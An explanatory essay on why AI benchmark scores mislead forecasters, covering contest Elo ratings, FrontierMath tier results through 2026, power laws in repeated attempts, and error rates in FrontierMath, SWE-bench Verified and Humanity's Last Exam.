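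A single rating also doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between types of problem. O4-mini-high had a rating of about 2500 on segment trees and about 1500 on interactive problems, whereas people's ratings varied less. Its overall rating therefore depends on which types of problem a contest includes. In the most recent contests that Zheng and colleagues examined, that rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900, although the model was the same. They suspect that organisers had started to choose problems that AI handles badly, to discourage cheating.

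The scale doesn't work at all for problems too hard for people to solve. At the 2025 ICPC finals, the 139 teams made four submissions on Problem C, all wrong. Those results set a lower limit on the problem's difficulty for people but no upper limit, as happens when every model fails a benchmark item. Nobody could have predicted from them that an AI system would solve the problem in less than half an hour.

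The reverse happens when a model solves every problem. If it solves ten problems rated 3500 in a row, the Elo formula implies, at 95% confidence, that its rating is at least 183 points above theirs. After a hundred in a row, the gap is at least 607 points. Neither result sets an upper limit, so any finite rating for such a model would depend mostly on the prior.

Adding harder contest problems helps only while some people can solve them, because the ratings are calculated from people's results. A problem that takes experts weeks, or that nobody has solved, has no Codeforces rating. In 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have used ratings to predict when models would solve problems rated 3000 or 3300, with an error of perhaps a year either way. The same method could not predict when models would solve research problems, because they have no ratings.

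## Why did FrontierMath scores mislead in both directions?

Contest ratings cover only problems that people can solve within a few hours. FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, includes problems that can take experts weeks. Its scores misled people twice. A score of 25% in December 2024 suggested that AI could do research mathematics, but it could not yet do so. A score of 6% on the hardest problems in July 2025 made such work look far off, but 14 months later a model scored 98% on a corrected version of those problems.

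### The problems and their tiers

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Every answer is a definite object, such as a large whole number, a matrix or a formula, so a program can check it. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short function that returns the answer. Only a right answer earns a point, and nobody grades the reasoning. Reviewers checked that the chance of guessing each answer without doing the mathematics was below 1%. At launch, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models scored above 90% on GSM8K and MATH.

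Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into four tiers. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025. Scores come from the problems Epoch AI has kept private, 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, so each Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points of the Tier 4 score.

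The Second Thoughts blog post *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* cites Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who explained that every FrontierMath problem has three difficulty ratings. Background is the level of knowledge required, from advanced high school to research. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and execution is the number of hours needed to compute the answer from there. All three describe difficulty for a person, but a language model has read far more mathematics than any one expert. A problem that is hard mainly because of its background may therefore be much easier for the model than its tier suggests.

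### A score of 25% in December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous record of 2%. Many people knew the benchmark through quotations from two Fields Medal winners. Terence Tao had called the problems "extremely challenging", and Timothy Gowers had said they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. But Epoch AI had shown them research-level problems rather than a typical sample. As Second Thoughts noted, roughly a quarter of the benchmark was only about as hard as the IMO. A model could therefore have scored 25% without solving any problem of the kind Tao and Gowers had described.

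The truth was in between. Glazer reported that about 40% of the problems solved by all the models Epoch AI had seen, not just o3, were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. If o3's solutions had the same mix, 10 of its 25 percentage points came from Tier 1, 12.5 from Tier 2 and 2.5 from Tier 3. It would then have failed about 60% of the easiest problems while solving a few of the hardest. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts rather than real mathematical understanding.

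David Matolcsi's *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) makes the fullest case for discounting the score. Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, recalls being "really freaked out" by the announcement and asking Glazer about it the next day. Glazer was also shocked, and expected o3 to win IMO gold easily. By March 2025 the public could use a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported an even higher score of 32% with a Python tool. Yet Matolcsi knew of no recent IMO problem it could solve, and on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition it did somewhat worse than he had in ninth grade.

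Matolcsi attributed most of this discrepancy to the form of the answers. When a problem must end in a number, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. Matolcsi had helped choose problems for contests of this type and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. FrontierMath was designed to avoid this weakness, but Matolcsi suspected that many of its problems still had it. School competitions and research both require proofs, which models were much worse at.

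The tier results seemed to support this. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3, only slightly less than the 32% it solved overall. A model that does about equally well on olympiad-level and research-level problems is probably neither a good high-school student nor a researcher. Matolcsi thought a similar share of the problems in each tier had turned out to need no new idea. If so, nobody outside Epoch AI could interpret a future score of 60%. The model might have improved by the equivalent of one school year, or it might have solved all the unexpectedly simple problems and started to solve the ones that required real insight.

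Glazer replied that the high scores came from conditions that the public could not reproduce. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11%, about a third of OpenAI's figure. In the high-scoring run, the model had reasoned at great length and was fairly good at catching its own errors. Matolcsi accepted this as an important correction, since the experiments with school problems had used the ordinary chat version. Part of the gap between the model's results on the benchmark and on those problems therefore came from running it differently. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the Epoch and OpenAI scores may also differ because OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems.

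Another reply came from a mathematician who had written some of the problems and had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement. Another contributor, Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully taken in this requirement. The problems also varied in whether they required deep knowledge of one field or a little knowledge of many. The mathematician agreed with Matolcsi that this made it hard to say what a score of 30%, 60% or 85% would mean.

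Some independent evidence supports the claim about shortcuts. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 of o3-mini's attempts at FrontierMath problems. They found that the model had excellent knowledge but little precision or creativity, and that it often relied on intuition where a mathematician would want a proof (Ho, Denain and Glazer, *Beyond benchmark scores*).

Matolcsi was probably right about what the score meant in early 2025, but olympiad proofs were not far off. Matolcsi had not said they were, and called the pace of progress very fast. An experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the IMO in July, seven months after the o3 announcement, so Glazer's first reaction was not far wrong about the date, though it was wrong about o3.

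### From 6% to 98% on Tier 4

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score on it was 6.25%, or 3 of the 48 private problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that most leading models scored zero. People bet on the best score at the end of that year in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The table compares those odds and two earlier expectations with the scores. The column for Tiers 1–3 has gaps.

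| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Expectation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | – | Tao: in the near term, solving the research-level problems would take an expert, or a semi-expert with AI and other software |
| December 2024 | o3 | 25% | – | Glazer: o3 would easily win IMO gold |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6% | |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Manifold, October: 50% chance of a year-end best of 10–20%, 28% chance of 20–30% |
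| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Manifold, December: 61% chance of 10–20%, 22% chance of 20–30% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | |
| About March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | |
| May 2026 | Google research system | – | 48% | |
| **June 12, 2026** | **Corrected version replaces the first** | | | |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | |
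| Late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 100% | |

Epoch AI measured most of these figures, but OpenAI measured o3's score, and the 48% is Google's figure, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. The scores for the corrected version come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which lists Epoch AI's data. In September, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

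The Manifold bettors did well: the best score published by the end of 2025 was 19%, inside the range they thought most likely. Over a few months, it is hard to beat a forecast that scores will rise somewhat from one quarter to the next. Longer extrapolations are less reliable. A straight line through 6% in July and 19% in December reaches 98% in mid-2028. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches 98% in September 2027, which is still a year too late.

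Some of that error came from the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June update corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7 others, so the highest achievable score on the first version may have been as low as 62%. Rescaling the early scores to that maximum moves the logistic date forward only to about May 2027. Epoch AI had also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, so even the pre-June scores in the table do not all come from the same conditions.

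The scores on the lower tiers gave a better warning. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of Tiers 1–3 and 19% of Tier 4. If we assume the problems within each set are equally hard, the Rasch model puts Tier 4 about one unit higher in difficulty than Tiers 1–3. A gain in ability that raised a model's score from 38% to 62% on Tiers 1–3 would then also raise it from 19% to about 38% on Tier 4. This calculation is crude because difficulty varies a great deal within each set, but it suggests that most Tier 4 problems were only slightly too hard for the models. By the time GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%, the estimated gap had halved to about half a unit.

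The number of problems that any model had ever solved also gave early warning of higher scores. When GPT-5 Pro set its record of 13%, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counted nine problems (19%) that some model had solved at least once. The best single score reached 19% soon afterwards. In January 2026 the count stood at 17 problems (35%), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% around March. Each time, a single run by the leading model soon matched or passed the combined total of all earlier models. The count was less useful as a ceiling on future scores. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that all existing models together would level off below 70%, which gave little indication of what their successors could solve.

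### Why the tiers were weak measures of difficulty

By mid-2026, there was no sign that Tier 4 was harder for models than Tiers 1–3, as it clearly should be if the tiers measured difficulty for models. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. That difference is less than one Tier 4 problem, so Tier 4 was not really easier either. The gap between tiers also depends on how people run a model. OpenAI's results for o3-mini were almost the same on Tier 3 as overall, while Epoch AI found that a version of the same model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3.

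Individual problems did not follow a single order of difficulty either. Before January 2026, models had solved 13 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 11 of these, but also solved four that no earlier model had solved. Chance explains part of this. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

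The answer-only format let models avoid some of the intended work. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems, found that models had correctly solved two of his Tier 4 problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A model can often compute the first few cases, spot a pattern and calculate the answer from it without proving that the pattern holds. Skipping the proof sometimes leads models to a wrong answer instead. One problem author thought that models kept failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. If they had tried, they might have noticed that the truth was more complicated.

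Shortcuts do not explain most of the later progress, though. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which it also solved. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed another solution mostly favourably, but thought its explanation lacked rigour.

In another case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. The solution was legitimate, because the rules allow literature searches and they are an ordinary part of research. But the author had estimated the difficulty for someone who would have to find the key ideas alone, and the problem was easier for anyone who could find the right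 paper.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but its models scored higher on the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%. If advance access to the answers had inflated the scores, we would expect the opposite pattern. With so few problems, the differences may be chance. The withheld problems may also have been easier, in which case the two parts of Tier 4 differed in difficulty by more than the tiers themselves did.

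### Problems that nobody had solved

All the problems in Tiers 1–4 have answers that their authors already know. In 2026 Epoch AI began testing models on problems without known solutions, starting with *FrontierMath*: Open Problems, a set of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Most require an object, such as a particular graph or polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check, and a program written for each problem checks the submissions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), this benchmark's tiers indicate how significant a solution would be to mathematicians. GPT-5.4 Pro, which could solve half of Tiers 1–3, solved none of the open problems it tried. This result is hard to interpret because Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the open problems have no solution of the required form.

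FrontierMath Erdős avoids that difficulty by asking for proofs. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI companies had already announced solutions to several, but Bloom had criticised the list as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only a small change to a well-known technique.

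Bloom therefore chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were still open. Each had to deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first scores on September 1. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. An earlier AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 unselected statements about Erdős problems, also about 3%, but those nine included problems far less studied than any on Bloom's list.

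GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but 3% on the test of open problems, so saturating Tier 4 did not imply that a model could solve important open problems on demand. When a problem has a known numerical answer, someone has already shown that existing methods are enough, and a model can stop once it has the number. For an open problem, nobody knows whether existing methods are enough, and the Lean format adds to the work. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because a known result missing from Lean's library had to be rebuilt.

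On the other hand, 3% did not mean that the rest was far away. Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, mostly with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Before August, all five were in the same category of hard open problems. Two turned out to be routine for this model, and the other three were near the limit of what it could do.

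The model completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 problems, and all 172 attempts failed. If the 56 were equally hard, its chance of success on any one attempt would be at most 1.7%, at 95% confidence, but nobody had reason to think they were. For a single problem with three failures, the same formula allows a success rate of up to 63%. The results showed that most of the 56 were too hard for the model at that budget, but not which ones or by how much.

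By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released on October 6, which presented proofs by an unreleased model. A quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty had been solved within about two months. This total combines results from different systems with unknown budgets, so it is not a benchmark score and should not be plotted on the same line as the 3%.

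Tier 4 had been a better guide to how AI would perform on research problems that people had already solved. In October, First Proof (2026), a project by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten unpublished research results to prove, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages. Expert reviewers graded the written arguments. GPT-6 Astra proved seven, and a system that used it as a component proved nine. Matolcsi's main doubt in 2025 had been whether success with numerical answers would carry over to proofs. By October 2026, it largely had.

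Fame was no better than tiers at predicting which open problems would stay unsolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. In the six months to December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025. The top ten include the Riemann hypothesis, and five of them were resolved. Problems ranked 101 to 300 were resolved at about the same rate as those ranked 31 to 100, so a forecaster who expected AI to solve obscure problems before famous ones would have had the order wrong.

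## Why do the last questions in a benchmark stay unsolved?

A model may fail a question because it can solve that question only rarely, because the question is beyond its ability, or because the question or its answer key contains a mistake. These three causes look the same in a single run, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Reason for failure | Results over many attempts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
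| Rare success | An occasional right answer | Likely to become routine as models get more reliable |
| Beyond the model's ability | No right answers | Needs a more capable model, at a date that is hard to estimate |
| Flawed item | Usually no answers marked right, and several models may agree on the same "wrong" answer | Usually unsolved until someone corrects the item |

More attempts can show which questions a model rarely solves, but not whether an unsolved question is flawed or is valid and too hard. Someone has to check the question itself to find out.

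### How scores rise with repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, pass@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over a benchmark's n items, where p is the model's chance of solving an item on one attempt:

pass@N = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − pₙ)^N] / n.

The part after the minus sign is the expected share of items still unsolved. Each item's contribution shrinks exponentially, but some shrink much faster than others. After 100 attempts, an item with a 10% success rate has almost no chance of remaining unsolved. An item with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance, and one with a 0.1% success rate has a 90% chance. Later gains therefore come almost entirely from items with very low success rates.

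The next table compares three invented benchmarks on which a model scores 25% with one attempt per item. On benchmark A, the success rate p is 25% for every item. On B, p ranges from 0 to 1, but it is below 12.5% for half of the items and below 0.1% for a tenth of them. On C, p is 50% for half of the items and exactly zero for the rest.

| Attempts per item | A: all equal | B: many tiny success rates | C: half impossible |
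|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 91% | 50% |

On B, the unsolved share roughly halves each time the number of attempts, N, grows eightfold. This is a power law, with the unsolved share proportional to N^(−1/3). The slow decline appears only in the average across items, because new successes depend on increasingly unlikely lucky events.

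Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why real models often show the same pattern. They used existing results from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The averages closely followed

−log(pass@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most items are solved, the left side nearly equals the unsolved share. On each individual problem, however, −log(pass@N) fell exponentially, as the formula for a single item predicts.

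Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the two facts are compatible only if success rates near zero follow a particular distribution. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of items with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. On benchmark B, b is 1/3, so the density near zero is proportional to p^(−2/3), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

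When the unsolved share of a benchmark falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, a smaller b means that more items have tiny success rates and gains are slower. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1 and about a thousand times as many if b is 0.1. If every item has a success rate above some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially instead.

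This theory also suggests a better way to predict the gains from more attempts. The usual method is to fit a straight line to pass@N on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across items from the number of successes on each, and calculate pass@N from that. An item with no successes in 100 attempts probably has a success rate below about 1%, so they fit a curve that places the right share of items in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual method's.

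For unsolved items, the method relies on the shape of the fitted curve, which assigns a success rate above zero to nearly every item. If half the items were impossible, as on benchmark C, the curve would wrongly predict that some of them would be solved.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include questions of varying difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to data with a striking pattern. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a new benchmark will follow a power law.

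### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, Greg Burnham used repeated attempts to estimate how much of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Some earlier evidence suggested that pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, which would mean that enough attempts would solve every problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The answers are almost impossible to guess, so a right answer among many attempts is unlikely to be luck.

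| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain in pass@N shrank by about one point with each doubling of N, whereas logarithmic growth would have added the same number of points each time. Burnham extended this pattern to predict about half a point from the next doubling and nothing after that, which would put GPT-5's limit below 50%. Burnham acknowledged that the curve might instead keep rising forever, but very slowly.

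A power law fits these figures poorly too. Under a power law, each doubling of N would multiply −log(pass@N) by the same factor, but the factor rose from 0.86 at the first doubling to 0.96 at the last. We would expect this if GPT-5 had almost no chance of solving a large group of problems, as on benchmark C.

As a check, Burnham picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This is good evidence against a large number of the unsolved problems being solvable, but a sample of ten cannot rule out a moderate number. If GPT-5 could have solved 32 of the 125 with 100 more attempts at each (26% of them, or 11% of the benchmark), there would still be a 5% chance of picking ten that it could not solve.

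Even the ten problems in the sample may not have been far beyond GPT-5. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once. If it made 1,000 attempts spread across ten such problems, there would be a 38% chance that it solved none of them.

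The same example shows how quickly such a problem can become easy. If the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 11%. At 90% per step the chance is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. A model can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly by becoming more reliable at steps it could already perform.

### The estimated cap of 70%

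Burnham next combined the 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 runs that Epoch AI had collected from other models or from GPT-5 in other settings. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups, so models from different companies had broadly similar strengths. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other group did.

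ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, was the exception, solving 27% of the problems on one attempt and 49% over 16 attempts, including 14 that no other group had solved. It was the only one of these systems with web search, which helps on problems that require obscure knowledge. Giving a model a new tool thus uncovered more solvable problems than running GPT-5 repeatedly.

Burnham estimated a limit for all these models together by first adding about 7 points to the 57% for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The other models had no comparable data, so Burnham assumed another 6 points for them, about the same as for ChatGPT Agent alone, which brought the total to 70%. Burnham allowed another 10% for flawed problems, which left about 20% of FrontierMath as valid problems that the models of October 2025 could not solve.

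### Errors in FrontierMath

Burnham chose 10% as a cautious allowance for flawed problems. When FrontierMath launched, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the benchmark's problems were flawed, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

Models' answers had exposed some of the errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a faulty grading program had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. It also found an error in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had intended a different answer. When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking, although models can also make the same tempting mistake.

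In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A thorough human review followed, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the final count was 42%. It described the errors as "small but critical". The changelog from Epoch AI gives the numbers by tier:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
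|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

Models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version but scored higher. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) compiled Tier 4 scores on both versions from several sources. GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and that of Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to about 76%.

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrections, which is barely possible. GPT-5.5 originally solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it had solved all 12 corrected problems, and none of its original 17 had been removed, it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Some of the rise probably came from chance or different test conditions. The Google system needed only eight more solutions, but its first score came from a run without the computing limits that applied to other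 models.

### Was the 70% estimate right?

The number of errors undermines Burnham's calculation. If 70% of the problems were within reach and 43% were flawed, at least 13% were both. Either models could match the answer key on some flawed problems, or the 70% cap was too high for the original version.

By October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and the reviewers found no error in 57% of problems. These need not be the same problems, because models can still score on some that contain errors. But many of the 125 unsolved problems may have been flawed rather than hard, including some of the ten that GPT-5 attempted another 100 times. We would expect about four of those ten to be flawed if errors were equally common among solved and unsolved problems, but nearly all ten could be if most errors prevented models from scoring.

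In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, or about 248 of 285 private problems. At least 83 of the problems it solved were ones no model had solved by October 2025. The old estimate may still be right, because it applied to older models and an older answer key. Reviewers had also corrected 123 problems in these tiers, so all 83 may have gone unsolved because they contained errors, not because they were too hard.

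Results on the corrected Tier 4 give clearer evidence of progress because the problems stay the same. GPT-5.2, a leading model released in December 2025, scores 32%, and the best score by any model is 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. GPT-5.2 failed to solve more than two-thirds of the problems in a single run, and newer models solved all of them within a year.

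Burnham had suggested watching whether gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would indicate better reliability, or from problems that none had solved, which would indicate greater ability. On the original Tier 4, both happened at different times. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in January 2026, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March, but Epoch AI reported that only one was new. In ten further runs, a standard version of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once (its pass@10), which matched the Pro version's score on one attempt. Those runs added one more new problem, bringing the total solved by any model to 20 of 48.

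Progress from January to March therefore came mostly from greater reliability. Claude Fable 5 then solved 36 of the 41 private problems on the corrected version, including at least 16 that no model had solved by March. The reviewers had corrected only 12 problems in the tier, so at least four of those 16 were solved without any change to the question or answer key.

The estimate may have been roughly right about the models of October 2025, and Burnham didn't present it as a limit on later models. The same article cited an Epoch AI projection that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. By March, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached only 50% on the original version, but Claude Fable 5 passed 70% on the corrected version before the end of June.

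### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

Flawed items can also make progress seem to slow. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

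The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed from the original programmer's. One task's tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In 26 others, the tests were too broad and checked for features that were not in the description. The remaining seven had other problems. Three engineers had checked every task when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, but their reviews did not prevent these flaws.

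The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if all of them were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. That maximum was less than three points above the record at the time, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken it for a limit on models' programming ability.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the flawed tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later release of the software had introduced it. The tasks come from public code, so models can learn the original fixes during training. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this, each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

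Claude Fable 5 later scored 95%, which left only 25 tasks unsolved, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of these successes may have come from good guesses about what the tests required, but others probably came from memory. A score can therefore exceed the ceiling that flawed tasks should impose, and the points above that ceiling are poor evidence of programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

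### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked each question using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final internal review. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid.

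Not every revision affects the score, because some corrected only the explanation that accompanies the answer. Zhai and colleagues therefore compared models separately on text questions whose wording or answer had changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
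| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that the changed questions were about a quarter of the text questions.

Most faulty answers were simply wrong. One question asked about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept every word, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The answer key listed a rate below 1 because its author had confused the theory with tiny numerical differences between the routines that graphics chips use to run the models.

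The models' confidence also pointed to errors. Zhai and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each answer and measured their calibration error, which is 0 when confidence matches accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revisions, because the model had often been confident in answers that didn't match the original key. Misworded questions can also lower confidence. When the experts corrected the wording, models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. High confidence in a rejected answer is therefore a reason to check the key, though low confidence doesn't prove that a question is sound.

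These gains may be somewhat too large because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when checking and revising questions, which could favour corrections that models agree with. But experts made the final decisions, and examples such as the acceptance rate are clear mistakes. As with FrontierMath, the corrections changed the models' scores much more than their ranking.

### Why flawed items collect among the unsolved ones

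As models improve, they solve more of the valid items, but the flawed ones mostly stay where they are. Flawed items therefore make up a growing share of those left. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 8 of which have a wrong answer key, and models never happen to give the wrong answer that the key requires. The share of flawed items among the unsolved ones is then

8 / (100 − number solved).

| Items solved | Items unsolved | Flawed share of unsolved items | Score on the 92 valid items |
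|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 16% | 54% |
| 80 | 20 | 40% | 87% |
| 90 | 10 | 80% | 98% |
| 92 | 8 | 100% | 100% |

If 8 questions in a 100-question benchmark are faulty, they hardly matter when a model has solved half of the benchmark. Once it has solved 90, up to 8 of the 10 remaining questions may be faulty and therefore useless for measuring the model's ability. That could leave only two valid questions, too few to estimate how difficult the last part of the benchmark is. A forecaster who treats all ten as very hard problems might predict years of further progress when the model has already solved nearly all the valid questions.

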